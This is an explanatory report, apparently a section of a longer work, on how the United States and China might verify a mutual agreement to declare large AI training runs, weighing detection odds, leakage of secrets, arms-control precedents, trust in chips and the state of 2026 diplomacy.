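A government can order its own companies to keep training logs, but rival states would have to agree to keep them. Each would have to decide that checking the other was worth what its own logs would reveal. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay for the security website War on the Rocks, examines this choice through a deliberately demanding case. In it, the United States and China agree to declare in advance every training run above a set number of FLOP on the chips the agreement covers, and to ban undeclared runs of that size.

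Each state would pass laws requiring its AI companies, cloud providers and data centres to keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and request access to a site if it suspected a breach. The two governments would agree in advance which breaches were serious and what consequences they would have.

The agreement would give each side warning of what the other was training, but it would not limit the size of declared runs. MIRI's draft treaty would ban large runs, but both depend on finding undeclared runs.

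### When each side would gain

Warning is most valuable to states that fear a surprise. Without it, each state has to guess what its rival is training, and may rush its own work in case it has guessed too low. Daley expects both states to benefit from warning if they believe that AI development will continue, that a small lead will not become permanent, and that the burden of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy.

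A simple calculation shows when this breaks down. Suppose a secret run is worth G to a state if nobody discovers it and costs the state C if somebody does. If the chance of discovery is p, cheating does not pay when:

p × C > (1 − p) × G, or p > G ÷ (G + C)

If a state would gain as much from a secret run as it would lose by being caught, a 50% chance of discovery is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance has to be above 90%, the level Shavit used to estimate the number of inspectors. If the gain is 99 times the loss, the chance has to be above 99%. A state that expects a secret run to give it a decisive lead would therefore be very hard to deter.

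A state with a large lead also has less reason to join an agreement. President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was at least a year ahead of China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Fist and colleagues recommend that the United States both speed up verification research and extend its lead, partly because a longer lead would give it more leverage in negotiations. By Daley's reasoning, a longer lead would also make the United States less interested in negotiating. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has shown which is stronger.

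The calculation also depends on how likely the cheating state thinks it is to be caught, which may differ from the inspectors' estimate. A government confident in its secrecy might expect a 20% chance where the inspectors calculate 90%. At 20%, the loss from being caught would have to be more than four times the gain to deter it. Joint tests of the monitoring equipment could bring the two estimates closer.

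Military work is harder still, because a state would have to open some of its most sensitive computers to its main rival. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that the prospects are much worse for detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons. An agreement on training runs could leave weapons out, but it would still have to include the data centres where armed forces train their models.

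### What the evidence gives away

A rival can learn a lot from even a short report. In the earlier example, a developer used 30,000 of its 50,000 chips to train a model for 90 days. From monthly totals alone, a rival could estimate the size of the run, see when it ended and guess when the model would be ready. Daley adds that records of chip use may show how quickly a state can assemble computing power, how reliable its equipment is and which sites do national-security work.

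The secretariat could be restricted to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a run exceeded 10^26 FLOP. One answer reveals little, but if the secretariat could choose a new threshold each time, ten answers would narrow the run's total compute to 1/1,024 of the original range. The parties would therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as the length of each answer.

Daley argues that secrecy and assurance can undermine each other in a loop:

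1. A state afraid of spying restricts what inspectors may see.
2. The other state is left with more doubt about whether it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks expose more secrets, which increases the original fear.

More capable monitoring software could make agreement harder to reach, even though it catches more cheating, because it can also expose more secrets. Software that can detect a hidden training run in power readings can also work out a company's development schedule from them. An inspected state also has to consider what future software might extract from data the verifier has stored.

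The loop is a prediction from the history of arms control, and no AI agreement has tested it. The methods described earlier could weaken the loop by giving the verifier hashes instead of data. Daley calls for "filterability", meaning inspectors can separate the fact they need from everything else, and the inspected state can check what they collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of unneeded information in six small verification tasks, but not in a full system facing a hostile state. An agreement also cannot control what intelligence agencies learn by combining its reports with their own sources.

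### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same choice between secrecy and assurance in early 1963, while negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the sites. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

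Suppose, for illustration, that the instruments recorded 100 unexplained tremors in a year, five of them secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random. Three visits would have a 14% chance of reaching the site of at least one test, and seven would have a 31% chance. Scientists could help estimate these chances, but each government would have to judge which chance was high enough to sign a treaty and how many visits were worth the risk of spying.

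The talks on a complete ban failed. Other disagreements remained, including how inspections would work. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that had made inspections necessary.

Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to show how politicians used the remaining doubt about detecting nuclear tests. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how difficult it was and how much the state would lose if caught. Politicians could not settle how much risk to accept from the physics alone.

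Negotiators on AI would face the same question when they chose p, the probability of detection, in Shavit's formula. For a prover with a million H100s and a rule against undeclared runs above 10^26 FLOP, the earlier example required 125 chip inspections a month for a 90% chance of detection. A government would need 38 a month if it accepted a 50% chance and 249 if it insisted on 99%. The parties would also have to decide how soon they needed to detect a violation, how to count a run spread across several companies, and when better algorithms had made the threshold too high.

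Daley proposes testing the monitoring system against threats that both sides have agreed on in advance, so that no one can invent new doubts at the last moment. Testers would disclose their funding, independent teams would repeat the work, and the results would include uncertainty ranges. A panel with security clearance could handle the most sensitive tests, but none of these measures would help if one side distrusted the panel.

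### Lessons from nuclear and chemical treaties

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes treaties by what they restrict. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts access to the technology behind a weapon. The treaties on land mines and cluster munitions ban the weapons but leave the technology available. New START let the United States and Russia keep nuclear weapons but limited their number. A cap on unattested compute would be closest to New START, while a duty to declare training runs would limit only secrecy.

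What inspectors can see from outside matters as much as the type of treaty. Daley cites a comparison by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and have no civilian use, so inspectors can recognise them from a distance. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspectors who enter the plant to check may see a company's trade secrets. The treaty banning biological weapons still has no standing inspection system, partly because of commercial secrecy.

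A data centre with thousands of chips is as easy to see as a missile silo, but telling from outside whether it is training AI is as hard as telling what a fermenter is producing.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer precedent because many chemicals have both civilian and military uses. Companies declare plants that handle certain chemicals, and an international body inspects them. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site on another member's territory. The inspected state must admit the inspectors but may shield unrelated secrets. No member used this power in the convention's first 25 years. Demanding an inspection is close to making a public accusation, so a similar power over data centres might also go unused.

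The comparison with AI fails in at least four ways:

- Some nuclear agreements rested on rough equality, since each side could destroy the other. A state that expects AI to give it a lasting monopoly has no similar reason for restraint.
- The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes slowly. The computation needed for a given AI ability has been falling about threefold a year.
- Inspectors can watch a missile being cut up. They cannot be sure that nobody has kept a copy of a model's weights.
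- AI has uses throughout the economy. An analyst at NIPP, an American defence think tank, calls it a "category error" to count and cap AI as if it were a weapon, because states are really competing over chips, factories, talent and energy.

The last objection is strong against limiting AI in general but weaker against the agreement Daley describes, which covers only very large training runs. In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, the Finnish research institute FIIA draws more from the politics around nuclear treaties than from their counting rules. Scientists built up shared knowledge, public opinion turned against certain uses, and rivals found it practical to reduce risks together.

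The most useful precedent may be the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested ways to detect nuclear explosions long before governments agreed to use them in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That took two decades, which is too slow for AI. Daley suggests short rounds of tests that each country could begin separately. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends bringing more technical experts into unofficial talks and giving a major role to American national laboratories, which have experience in monitoring.

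### Distrust of the other side's chips

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) connects the dispute to American lawmakers' proposals to track AI chips and disable them remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and nobody has published evidence of one in the H20.

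China may also have had a commercial motive. In August 2025 a television interviewer asked US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent about reports that China was telling its companies to avoid the H20. He said Beijing seemed worried about Nvidia's chips becoming the standard in China, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia, AMD China revenue deal could be model for others, says Bessent* (2025). Whatever the motive, China has already treated an American proposal to make chips traceable as a threat, and an attestation signed with Nvidia's keys would invite the same objection. The United States would have just as much reason to distrust a report signed by a Huawei chip.

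Inspecting the chips might not reveal whether they have been sabotaged. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture by changing only the impurities that control its transistors. The circuit layout stays the same, and the change is very hard to find even with an electron microscope.

Cankaya's design, described earlier, avoids this problem because each side relies only on its own processors. *Verification for International AI Governance* instead suggests monitoring hardware in each data centre and a separate data centre that both sides have verified. Building one trusted site is easier than making every chip trustworthy, but both sides would have to trust the same machines.

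Both proposals require a state to let a rival's equipment or inspectors into some of its most valuable buildings. Cankaya's proposal also uses a program that imitates Nvidia GPUs, so American inspectors would need a new version to check work done on Huawei chips.

### Fault or cheating

Even if both sides trust the equipment, some checks will fail by accident, and the parties cannot punish every failure or accept every excuse.

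Suppose an honest state has a 5% chance of failing a particular check and a cheating state has a 90% chance. If a state fails, the probability that it is cheating also depends on how likely cheating seemed beforehand.

| Chance of cheating before the check | After one failure | After a second, independent failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 77% |
| 5% | 49% | 94% |
| 20% | 82% | 99% |

After one failed check, an official who initially put the chance of cheating at 1% would still think the state was probably honest, while one who started at 20% would think it was probably cheating. A second failure would bring their estimates much closer together, which is a good reason to gather more evidence before punishing anyone. But the failures have to be independent, and they aren't if both checks use the same faulty software.

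The parties should agree on the steps before anything goes wrong, because afterwards each will prefer the procedure that suits its own case. Based on Daley's proposals and the methods described earlier, a sequence might be:

1. Each side repeats the failed check on its own equipment.
2. The prover supplies more records inside the closed facility.
3. Inspectors visit the site under rules that protect unrelated work.
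4. If the doubt remains, the prover accepts more frequent inspections.
5. The other state suspends trade benefits that the two sides had granted each other.

Each step needs a deadline. If each of the first three took two weeks, the inspectors would finish after 42 days. By then a prover with 100,000 H100s could have completed the 29-day run described earlier and copied the model. Daley therefore wants evidence during training and a rapid way to challenge it.

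Governments could also misread failures outside the monitoring system. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing, warn that governments may struggle to tell a malfunctioning AI system from a deliberate attack. A training log would not show which had occurred, but a direct line between the two governments could give them time to investigate.

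### Where diplomacy stands

The US and Chinese governments have begun to set up such a line. They first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. In May 2026, President Trump and Xi agreed to start a new official dialogue on AI.

Pressure for verification has also come from inside the AI companies. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 of their employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development,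 in which AI systems help build their successors. They did not ask for a slowdown now. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi supports the request but would go somewhat further.

The experts Nolan interviewed said no company could credibly slow down alone, so the companies want a neutral body to confirm that their rivals are slowing down too. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September asked the companies to start sooner by negotiating a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify. Neither the companies' request nor the letter specifies attested logs.

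In September, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, spent 12 hours preparing for a summit in Washington. According to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*, Bessent wanted an "incident line" and then shared procedures for threats such as uncontrollable AI agents. The summit produced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and an agreement to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Both outcomes appear in the American fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and in the Chinese announcement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Trump also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

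Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But VOA (2026) reported that days before the meeting the incident channel was still not working, and the two sides relied on direct contact between senior officials.

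The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced two spoken commitments on AI. Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would contain or when they would be negotiated. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement.

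None of these announcements mentions training logs, inspections or limits on compute. As of late November 2026, neither government had publicly proposed that the two countries attest their training runs to each other or cap unattested compute. An incident channel carries only what a government chooses to report, so neither side has to prove anything.

The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules. China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that could set them, as Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation". A bilateral agreement might avoid that dispute, since each country could enforce the rules on its own companies. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A works this way, with other states checking the results.

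Chip controls are another source of friction. The American rule on identifying cloud customers, described in the previous section, took effect on the day the leaders met. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed it, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A verification agreement would need similar customer records, but China first encountered this requirement as part of an effort to deny it chips. China might find the requirement easier to accept if it applied to both countries.

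### People have to act on the evidence

A working monitoring system only supplies evidence, and officials still have to decide what to do about it. In October 2017, a joint investigation by the United Nations and the chemical-weapons inspectorate concluded that the Syrian government had used sarin, a nerve gas. In November, Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. The Chemical Weapons Convention had a permanent inspectorate and nearly universal membership, but neither could make a powerful state accept an unwelcome finding.

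Officials can also act on a wrong conclusion. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because they were wrongly convinced that it had weapons programmes. If a data centre failed an audit, a government that already expected cheating could wrongly conclude that its rival had cheated, while one that wanted to save the agreement might explain away a real violation.

Critics of Plan A say this problem exists at home as well as abroad. The failures that the AI Futures Project imagined for the plan include regulators who defer to companies and leaders who approve systems whose risks they underestimate. Monitoring equipment would not prevent either. Algorism, a group that reviewed the plan, proposes that the people who judge the evidence commit to telling the truth and correcting their mistakes. The standard is sensible, but the group does not explain how anyone would enforce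 it on a president.

The plan relies on incentives. Each country would keep its newest computers where the other could reach them if the agreement collapsed. The risk to those computers could deter a leader from openly withdrawing. It would help less when an audit leaves it unclear whether anyone has broken the agreement.

Domestic politics may prevent a government from acting even when its leader wants to. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A imagines an American president quickly reorganising national computing and committing the country to a decade of inspections. Private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money and courts decide property disputes. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, blames the decline of nuclear arms control partly on domestic politics that punish compromise. The AI Futures Project, in *AI 2040*,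 calls Plan A a recommendation and not a prediction.
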